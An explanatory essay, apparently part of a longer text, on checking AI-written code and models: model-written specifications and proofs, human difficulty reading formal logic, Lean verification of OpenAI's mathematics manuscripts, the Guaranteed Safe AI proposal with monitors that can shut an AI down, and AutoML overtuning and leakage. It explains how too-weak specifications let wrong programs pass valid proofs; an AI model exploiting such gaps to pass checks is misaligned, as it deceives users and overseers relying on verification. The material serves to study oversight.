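A synthesiser that works from temporal logic needs a person to write the specification as a formula. A language model can write the specification itself from a request in English, along with a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "vericoding". A proof checker, which is conventional software, then tests every step of the proof. If the proof passes, nobody has to read it or the program. Someone still has to read the specification, because the checker has no information about what the user wanted.

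### How a model writes all three parts

Feng and colleagues built a tool called LeetProof on top of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In one of their examples, the program must decide whether a list of numbers could have come from sorting a list and then moving some numbers from the front to the back, as in [3, 4, 1, 2]. The language model first wrote a specification that defined a drop as a number followed by a smaller one, counting the first number as following the last. The specification required the program to return "true" exactly when the list has at most one drop.

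The model then wrote a program that goes through the list and counts the drops. To prove something about a loop, a verifier needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. The main invariant here is that the counter equals the number of drops among the positions examined so far, so when the loop reaches the end of the list, the counter must equal the total number of drops.

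LeetProof turned the program and its invariants into 18 logical conditions that together imply correctness. Automatic solvers proved 14 of them. The other four went to a language-model agent, which splits hard goals into smaller ones and looks up known theorems. Its faulty proofs do no harm because Lean rejects them all.

LeetProof, using GPT-5.2 with a budget of $5 per problem, fully proved its programs for 28 of 50 programming exercises. For another 18, it produced a program but an incomplete proof, and Feng and colleagues report that further work could finish all of these proofs. GPT-5.2 managed 17 of the 50 when it wrote programs and proofs directly in Lean. The exercises were of easy to medium difficulty, so the results give little indication of how the method would do on a large codebase.

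### A sorting program that returns an empty list

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts numbers, and the model formalises this as "the output is in order":

for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]

The empty list satisfies this formula because it has no two positions to compare. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would therefore pass with a valid proof. An extra clause can exclude this program, but other unwanted programs may still pass. The table shows which outputs still pass for the input [3, 1, 3].

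| Requirements on the output | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same length, same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | None |

Only [1, 3, 3] satisfies the last version, which determines the output for every list of numbers. However, that version does not limit how long the program may take. A program that tries every possible ordering would satisfy it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. If the user is sorting customer records by surname, the clauses also do not determine which of two Smiths comes first. Many users would expect the two to stay in their original order, but few would think to ask for it.

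Experts can overlook a gap between a specification and its intent. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

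### Soundness and completeness

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give names to the two ways a specification can go wrong. Let I be the set of input–output pairs that fit the user's intent, and F the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful if F = I, which combines two conditions:

- Soundness: F ⊆ I, so the specification accepts nothing that the user would reject.
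- Completeness: I ⊆ F, so the specification accepts everything that the user would accept.

"The output is in order" is complete but unsound as a specification of sorting. These terms can be confusing, because Lahiri and Feng and colleagues swap them, and Kress-Gazit and Torfah also use "complete" for what Agarwal and colleagues call sound. It is safer to call an unsound specification "too weak" and an incomplete one "too strong".

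A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible faults with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. Positions start at 0, and the program returns −1 if the number is absent.

| Faulty part | What it requires | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
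| Precondition | Each number is larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Precondition | The list has the stated length | Accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] |
| Postcondition | The returned position holds the number | Rejects −1 when 24 is not in the list |
| Postcondition | The returned position holds the number, or −1 if absent | Accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

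A postcondition that requires too little is more dangerous than one that requires too much, because nothing warns the user. The same is true of the formulas in reactive synthesis. A precondition is more dangerous when it requires too much, because the proof covers only the inputs that the precondition allows. Under the first precondition in the table, a program that returns any position holding 20 would pass, because a list without repeats has at most one such position. The same program could return the wrong position for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], a valid input that the proof does not cover.

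### How well models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues tested models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Each model received a problem in English and had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It could run Verus and try its draft on three sample tests, all of which a good specification should accept. Each problem had a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50.

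Each specification was scored on hidden tests. Verus formulas do not normally run as programs, so to run these tests Agarwal and colleagues extended a feature that translates the formulas into executable code. The contests' official tests supplied examples that a specification should accept. Most of the examples to reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. When a hack worked, the broken program's output served as a realistic wrong answer. The average problem had 158 examples to accept and 76 to reject, and a specification had to get all of them right.

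| Model | All tests passed | All "accept" tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The difference between the two columns represents specifications that are too weak, meaning that they accept everything they should but also something they should not. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this was 19 per cent of all problems. The last three models often wrote formulas that did not compile, so their scores partly reflect how well they write Verus.

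A model can often solve a problem that it fails to specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one right answer per input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The model had written a correct Python program for 153 of them. It also missed errors in its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones when asked to review them.

Newer models may well score higher. But contest problems are short, and their writers state the input limits and output format unusually carefully. Agarwal and colleagues expect specifications for real software with many files to reveal further weaknesses. They also note that a finite set of tests cannot rule out every fault, so some specifications that passed may still be wrong.

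### Testing a specification before the program exists

LeetProof tests a specification before it writes any code. The language model supplies about ten test cases, and for each one the tool checks that:

- the input satisfies the precondition;
- the expected output satisfies the postcondition;
- no other output satisfies the postcondition.

For the third check, the tool tries random outputs and small changes to the expected one, such as flipping "true" to "false" or deleting an element from a list. In the rotated-list problem, one draft postcondition required only that if the program returned "true", the list had the right form. The tool tried "false" for the list [1, 2, 3], and the postcondition accepted it. A program that always returned "false" would have passed. The same check could have exposed the empty list in the sorting example, but it works only when each input has a single right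 answer.

Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with human-prepared ones for 188 problems in the VERINA benchmark. In 150 cases the two were logically equivalent. In another 33, LeetProof's version differed but was acceptable, because the benchmark's own specification was faulty, the problem was ambiguous, or the preconditions differed harmlessly. Two specifications were stricter than necessary and three were wrong, so about 97 per cent matched the intent. This figure is not comparable with the much lower Codeforces scores, because the problems and scoring methods were different.

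Random testing caught two faulty specifications that a language-model judge had approved. It missed three other faulty specifications because the model's test cases happened to satisfy their mistaken constraints. When one model writes both the specification and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

In the comparison, Feng and colleagues also found faults in 16 of VERINA's 189 reference specifications and 18 of the 161 entries in CLEVER, a similar benchmark. Of these 34 faults, 28 were postconditions that were too weak. Researchers had been using these specifications to judge other people's tools. Random testing found 13 of VERINA's faults in nine minutes, while checking for logical equivalence with an AI prover took about eight hours.

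### Asking the user about examples

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that translating informal intent into checkable specifications is the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. He gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that was repeated. Better reasoning about the code cannot settle which result the user wants, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

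He recommends spending the user's attention where it resolves the most ambiguity. A system called TiCoder does this by asking the user about an input for which its candidate programs give different outputs, much as Stoica and colleagues propose. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it.

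The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it supports the idea that people can judge an example more easily than a formula. However, examples won't expose a wrong assumption that all the candidate programs share, because the programs' outputs will agree and TiCoder will have no difference to ask the user about.

Partial specifications can still be valuable. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection from real Java projects. A specification can catch bugs by excluding only some wrong behaviour, but a user who plans not to read the program needs it to exclude all the wrong behaviour that matters.

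### Whether people can read formal specifications

Researchers have tested how well people read formal logic, mostly with temporal logic for robots. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the researchers attended a talk about robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), and nobody in the partly trained audience pointed it out.

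They used answers from 90 students to find common mistakes, then tested a class of 57 students, 29 researchers with LTL experience, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Students, written survey | 23% | 47% |
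| Researchers | 15% | 28% |
| Students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", so that a rule meant to hold forever applied only at one moment. When reading formulas, half the class and nine of the 11 students who thought aloud missed that "red until green" in LTL guarantees that green eventually comes on. Another formula required that whenever the red light is on, it goes off at the next step and comes back on at the one after. Some participants said the light would blink forever, overlooking that a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, just as the empty list satisfies "in order".

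Someone approving a specification has to predict everything it allows, which is harder than translating a formula. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this kind of prediction with 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification of how the robots on one team would move. The specification was in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical conditions to operators such as "always" and "eventually". It was shown as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

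Participants answered 45 per cent correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged about 50 per cent. Participants were biased towards "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

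Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, and participants who had it were as confident when wrong as when right. The English text and the decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. The specifications were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone besides the papers' own authors.

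In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy by making people work through a specification's consequences. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications. One group only gave answers. The other two had to support their answers by drawing paths that the specification allowed, and for one of these groups, software checked that the paths satisfied the specification. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants chose between two answers, instead of three as in the earlier study, so guessing would have been right half the time and the result is not clearly an improvement.

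Most participants in both game studies were members of the public with brief training. A specialist who reads specifications every day might do much better, and a postcondition for a sorting program may be easier to understand than a rule about movement over time. But experts also approved the specification that an empty list satisfies, and the faults in VERINA and CLEVER were still there when the benchmarks were published. People seem especially likely to miss faults that make a specification too weak, which are the ones that let a wrong program pass.

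Greenman and colleagues' findings have led to changes in Alloy, a language for modelling software. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of permitted behaviour alongside a specification, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. TiCoder's questions and LeetProof's test cases give users concrete examples to judge. However, Hurley and colleagues' participants produced their own examples but judged specifications no better, so it may matter who chooses the examples. People may tend to think of cases that fit the specification, while a tool can search for one that breaks it.

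### What Lean settled in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, and mathematicians had to decide which to read. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have proofs in Lean.

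A Lean proof settles whether the formal statement follows from its assumptions, however badly the manuscript explains the argument and however many other problems the model failed to solve. Results without a Lean proof depend on readers to find errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so either nobody had formalised the argument or the formal version differed from the written one.

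The manuscripts have been hard to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his area of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

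Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That record would matter most for the unverified manuscripts, because a model that attempts thousands of problems will sometimes produce a convincing but wrong argument, and readers need to know how often.

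noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examines an earlier set of proofs from OpenAI. It points out that even after Lean verifies a proof, a person must judge whether the Lean statement is the conjecture named in the title. If it isn't, the result is "a theorem that is true and off target". For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Without "larger than n", the statement is trivially true, because p = 3 works for every n, and Lean would accept the proof.

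Some other checks require no mathematical judgement. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that lets an unfinished proof through, and a user can declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. noze found neither in the ten main files. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each result solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem, but that claim still depends on an accurate translation into Lean.

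Mathematicians have an advantage over people who commission software, because a well-known conjecture has an agreed statement that many experts understand, while most programs have no agreed statement of what they should do. Lean's main library also already defines many of the concepts such conjectures use. But mathematicians usually want more from a proof than certainty. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports doubts about whether people can understand the model's reasoning well enough to build on it, and Lean does not help with that.

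### Guaranteed Safe AI

A Lean proof concerns a mathematical object, but many of the risks from AI come from its effects on people and the physical world. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to extend proof to such effects in a paper called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
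- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. People examine the world model and the safety specification instead, just as users of verified code examine the specification rather than the program. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded related research through a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple.

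In many cases the guarantee would be a limit on a probability. If S is the set of acceptable outcomes and P_M is the probability according to the world model M, the verifier might show that

P_M(S) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small number. Real probabilities may differ from the model's. If they differ by at most δ for any set of outcomes, the real chance of an acceptable outcome is at least 1 − ε − δ. A better verifier can reduce ε, but only evidence about the world can show that δ is small.

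The risk from a small omission in the world model grows over time. Suppose the model leaves out a fault that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring with each action the system takes. The chance that it occurs at least once in T actions is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵀ. For a system that acts 10,000 times a second, like the tokamak controller, this is about 2 per cent after two seconds and 63 per cent after 100 seconds. The proof would remain valid throughout, because it applies only to the model.

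### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued against the proposal in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He says a proof about a model cannot strongly guarantee anything about the physical world, because any model of the world is an approximation. He adds that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model, such as human bodies and societies, whose starting conditions nobody could measure precisely enough. To prove that a machine will never make harmful DNA, for example, someone would need a formal account of which sequences can harm people.

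Advocates such as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that powerful AI could find proofs that people cannot, while a simple program checks them. Progress in vericoding makes this more plausible than it was in 2023. But it only makes proofs easier to find, which doesn't address Dickson's main objection about whether the model is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues address that objection more directly by allowing the world model to include uncertainty. The model can describe a range of possibilities, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in all of them, much as engineers design a bridge for heavier loads than they expect. However, a wider range leaves fewer actions that the verifier can prove safe. An AI system that never acts may easily satisfy the safety specification, like the controller that never grants a request, but it would be useless.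 A wide range can also omit the factor that matters. The simulator used to train the tokamak controller did not model the coils' mountings, so uncertainty about the quantities it did include would not have revealed the strain on the mountings.

Another reply is to choose narrower guarantees. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesizer's software makes only sequences on an approved list, rather than that the machine is harmless. This requires no model of the human body, although biologists still have to decide what goes on the list and someone has to stop people from tampering with the machine. Narrow guarantees seem achievable where engineers already have good models, as they do for parts of the electricity grid, but they do not guarantee that a general-purpose AI system is safe.

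Someone must also judge whether the safety specification is right. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". The participants in the game studies struggled with specifications of fewer than 100 symbols on a small grid, where the intent was simply to win. A safety specification for an AI system in the real world would probably be much longer, and its readers would disagree about some of the intent. They would also have to read the world model.

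Finally, advocates propose monitoring the system after deployment. If observations stop matching the world model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system or shut the AI down. This reduces the need for a perfect model, provided the monitor measures something that reveals the mismatch and the system can reach a safe state. An engineer can safely cut the power to a DNA machine at almost any time, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that can land it.

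## Automated machine-learning pipelines

Nobody can write a formula that determines which patients will develop a kidney injury or which borrowers will repay a loan, so developers train models on past cases with known outcomes. They still have to decide how to clean the data, what kind of model to use and how to configure it. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, automates these decisions by searching through the options.

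The user of an AutoML tool typically supplies a table of data, the name of the column to predict, a metric such as accuracy, and a time limit. The tool chooses how to prepare the data, which learning algorithm to use, and how to set the algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. These choices define a pipeline that turns raw data into predictions. Some tools also choose the architecture of a neural network, meaning its layers and the connections between them.

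### Choosing an algorithm and its settings together

The best settings depend on the algorithm, and the best algorithm depends on how well someone has set it up, so a tool has to choose both at once. *Auto-WEKA* (2012) calls this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH. Let A be an algorithm and λ its settings. The tool divides the data K times into a training part and a validation part, and looks for the A and λ that minimise

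(1/K) Σᵢ L(A, λ, trainᵢ, validᵢ)

where L is the loss, such as the error rate, on validation part i of a model trained on training part i. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, the tool cuts the data into five parts, trains on four of them, scores the model on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once for validation. A cheaper method, called holdout, uses a single division.

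Auto-WEKA searched the classification algorithms in Weka, an existing software collection, and had 786 settings to choose, including which algorithm to use. According to *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods* (2020), the tool treats the choice of algorithm as a hyperparameter at the root of a tree whose branches hold each algorithm's own settings.

Grid search, which tries every combination of settings, is impractical when there are many settings. Ten settings with five values each allow almost ten million combinations, which would take more than 18 years to test at one minute each. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) explain in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* that much of the effort also goes to settings that hardly affect the result. Random search avoids the fixed grid but does not use the results of earlier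 trials to choose new ones.

### One round of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It fits a surrogate model that predicts the validation error of untried settings, with an estimate of its own uncertainty. A common rule is to try the settings with the largest expected improvement. If b is the lowest error so far, and the surrogate predicts an error of μ with standard deviation σ, the expected improvement is

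(b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (b − μ)/σ

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the lowest error so far is 12 per cent and the tool is considering two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the current best | 11.5% | 0.5 points | 0.54 points |
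| In an unexplored region | 13.0% | 3.0 points | 0.76 points |

The second candidate will probably be worse than the current best, but it could be much better, so the tool tries it. It trains the pipeline, measures the validation error and refits the surrogate. If the error is 15 per cent, the surrogate predicts poor results in that region with more confidence, and the tool may choose the first candidate in the next round. The tool continues until the time runs out, then returns the pipeline with the lowest validation error. Some tools instead return a combination of several good models.

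### From architecture search to agents

Later tools searched larger spaces. From about 2016, researchers used neural architecture search to automate the design of the network itself. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) describes how AutoML-Zero searched for new learning algorithms built from low-level mathematical operations, rather than relying on existing ones.

Most users today have more conventional tools. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) reports that AutoGluon, a free software library, performs at a near-expert level on standard benchmarks. Microsoft, Google and H2O sell platforms that also simplify deployment. The paper adds that people still need a basic understanding of machine learning to use these tools effectively.

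Companies have also begun to give the work to language-model agents, which can change a pipeline's code as well as its settings. *AutoLR* (2026) describes agents that improve the recommendation models behind feeds of posts and videos. The agents implement proposed changes, train the models and evaluate them offline, on recorded data. They completed 1,586 evaluations and became the main way to make routine model improvements in the two settings studied. Other agents attempt whole research projects, but here engineers still control the specification. They define the objectives, the evaluation rules, the code that agents may change, and the metrics that a new model must not harm. Conventional software runs the evaluator.

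### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a tool tries 1,000 pipelines, each with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent, and scores them on the same 1,000 validation examples. Assume also that their errors are independent. An average pipeline gets 900 examples right, but luck moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The winning pipeline will therefore appear to be about 93 per cent accurate, although it is no better than the others.

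A longer search makes the exaggeration worse. The best of ten pipelines would appear to be about 91.4 per cent accurate, and the best of 100 about 92.3 per cent. More validation data reduces the exaggeration. With 10,000 examples, the best of 1,000 pipelines would score only about 91 per cent. The exaggeration is also smaller when pipelines resemble one another and make mistakes on the same examples, as real ones often do.

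A held-out test corrects the estimate. The user sets aside another 1,000 examples before the search begins and uses them once, on the winner. The luck that made this pipeline win does not carry over to the new examples, so its expected score is 90 per cent, and 95 per cent of the time it will score between about 88 and 92 per cent. But if the user tests the top twenty pipelines on the held-out examples and keeps the best, the test becomes another round of selection, and under the same assumptions the new winner would appear to be about 91.7 per cent accurate.

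The problem can grow when one search starts from the result of another. *AutoLR* identifies a risk when a single offline run can change the baseline for later experiments. If a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent scores 93 per cent by luck and becomes the baseline, the agents may later reject a model with a true accuracy of 92 per cent.

### How often tuning picks a worse model

In the example, selection did no harm except to the user's expectations, because all the pipelines were equally good. When pipelines differ, luck can also lead the tool to discard a better one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens. They looked at the sequence of settings that each search held as its best so far and compared the last of them with whichever had the lowest error on separate test data. Their measure is

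relative overtuning = (final error − lowest error) / (first error − lowest error)

where all three are errors on the test data. If the first settings had an error of 20 per cent, the search later reached 15 per cent, and then moved to settings with an error of 17 per cent because they had a better validation score, the relative overtuning is 2/5, or 0.4. A value above 1 means that the search ended with something worse than it started with.

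Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of published tuning runs. They left out the runs in which tuning hardly improved the test result, about 38 per cent of the total, because the measure becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. About 60 per cent of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10 per cent had a value above 1 on the measure. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs.

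In an analysis of 14,400 runs from one collection, each of which tried 500 settings, small datasets and flexible models increased the risk of overtuning. Longer searches also increased it, although the effect levelled off. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times reduced both the frequency and the size of the losses, but it required training each candidate 25 times. In a smaller comparison, Bayesian optimisation led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the losses were smaller.

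Other studies that Schneider and colleagues review suggest that the problem mainly affects small datasets. An experiment with Auto-sklearn, another AutoML tool, found the gap between validation and test scores mostly on datasets with 1,000 examples or fewer. A study of Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model, found little sign of serious overfitting, even though competitors had repeatedly checked their models against the same public test set.

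Using a separate set of examples to choose the final settings can make the resulting models worse, even though it may seem safer. It did so in one researcher's test on 118 datasets, because it left less data for the search. A user with little data therefore has to balance a better search against a more precise estimate of its result.

### What a held-out test cannot correct

Testing a model on held-out examples does not expose a wrong metric, because the test uses the same metric. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the user asks for the highest precision, which is the fraction of flagged patients who are ill. A model that flags one obvious case and misses the other 49 has a precision of 100 per cent, and it will probably do equally well on a held-out set. To detect the problem, the user would have to check another quantity, such as the share of ill patients that the model finds.

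A held-out test also fails when there is leakage, meaning that the data contain information the model will not have in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink helped to predict the diagnosis. Held-out photographs from the same clinics would contain the same ink, so the model would score well on them. But a model that helps to make the diagnosis has to work on photographs taken before a doctor has marked anything.

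A tool that compares thousands of pipelines is likely to find one that exploits the ink, because using the ink lowers the validation error. Someone who looked through the photographs might notice the ink without understanding the model. But to recognize the problem, they would also have to know that the ink would be absent when the model is used, which they could not learn from the images or the metric.

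### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

Even with a sensible metric and no leakage, the data may not determine which model the tool should return. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions.

Epidemic forecasts show how models that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. If β is 0.45 and D is 4, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30 per cent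 of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 12 per cent. A computer fitting the early data would choose between them according to where its search happened to start.

To look for this in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. They were almost equally accurate on standard test images, so the researchers tested them on altered images and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

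| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones, and a copy's score on standard images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, the differences were small, though larger than chance would explain. How serious the problem is therefore depends on which condition changes.

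The same team found similar differences in models built for practical use:

- Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.
- One hundred language models identified whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0 to 96.5 per cent accuracy. The correlation between their gender associations for different jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.
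- One thousand genetic scores for predicting eye pressure performed about equally well on British patients, but much less consistently on patients whom the study classed as non-British.

A test of ten skin-disease models was less conclusive. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of the difference.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from patients' records. Doctors diagnose this condition from a blood test, which most patients have as part of their routine morning tests. Patients whose condition worries their doctors have extra tests at other times. A model can therefore learn from the timing and choice of tests, even if nobody intended it to, and these depend partly on how the hospital organises its work. When the researchers altered the recorded times and removed tests irrelevant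 to the diagnosis, the predictions became worse and the 15 versions differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records.

The same experiment suggests a remedy, because a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test. The search could therefore have met this extra requirement without losing accuracy, but someone first had to realise that the timing of tests might differ between hospitals and that the model should not depend on it. This constraint was unstated, like the strain on the tokamak's coils.

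These experiments probably understate the variation in AutoML, because a tool compares pipelines that differ in much more than a random seed. D'Amour and colleagues expected varying other choices to reveal more differences. But they acknowledge earlier research in which larger models trained on more data did better on both standard tests and altered images. A standard score can therefore help a user reject a poor model, even if it is little help in choosing among good ones. AlphaChip's repeated training runs similarly had nearly equal proxy costs but very different timing.

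### Why neither the model nor the choice of pipeline can be read

An AutoML user faces two kinds of opacity. The trained model may be a neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, which nobody can follow from input to output. The tool also cannot explain its choice of pipeline the way a data scientist could. *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that two interviewees said AutoML adds a second layer to the black box of machine learning, and it calls the result a "double black-box".

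A complete log of the search would only partly help. It might show that the tool tried one pipeline because the surrogate's prediction for it was uncertain, and kept it because its validation error was 11.2 per cent when the next best had 11.3 per cent. Readers could not learn from the log why that pipeline suits these patients or whether the difference was luck. A data scientist who removed the time-of-day column from the hospital records could explain that staffing patterns vary between hospitals, so anyone taking over the work would know not to restore it. The log would contain no such reason, even if the tool had removed the same column.

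Many users do not get a log either. Sun and colleagues suggest that commercial platforms treat their search methods as trade secrets, or assume ordinary users would not understand them. One participant said a cloud platform would not let customers download the finished model.

If the tool returns a small decision tree, a person can read it and perhaps notice that it depends on ink or on the time of day. But the tool would still have selected that tree over thousands of others because of its score.

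### What users check

Sun and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work in 2022. They included software engineers, researchers and a marketing manager, and had between two and 16 years of experience with machine learning. Some had found ways to check results from outside:

- An engineer at a finance company ran the existing credit-scoring model and the new one on the same cases. A large difference suggested a problem.
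- A data scientist whose platform reported only precision complained that other metrics were missing. Another participant checked by hand whether numerical predictions were reliable.
- An engineer at a social network looked at how the training, validation and test scores changed during training, and trusted the result if the curves made sense.
- A researcher compared several searches run with different settings.

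The comparison with the old credit model is the only one of these checks that uses a separate record of what the company wants. It would catch a new model that rejects most applicants, but it would also flag a real improvement and miss any mistakes the new model shares with the old one. Learning curves can show that a model is memorising its training data, but they look normal when the metric is wrong or the data contain a leak.

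Some requirements never reached the tool. A research manager who worked with traditional industries said that a supply-chain model should keep a reasonable level of stock, but someone outside the industry would not know to ask for this. He talked to experts and turned what they said into an objective for the model. He considered this the most valuable part of the work and said he could not do it with AutoML.

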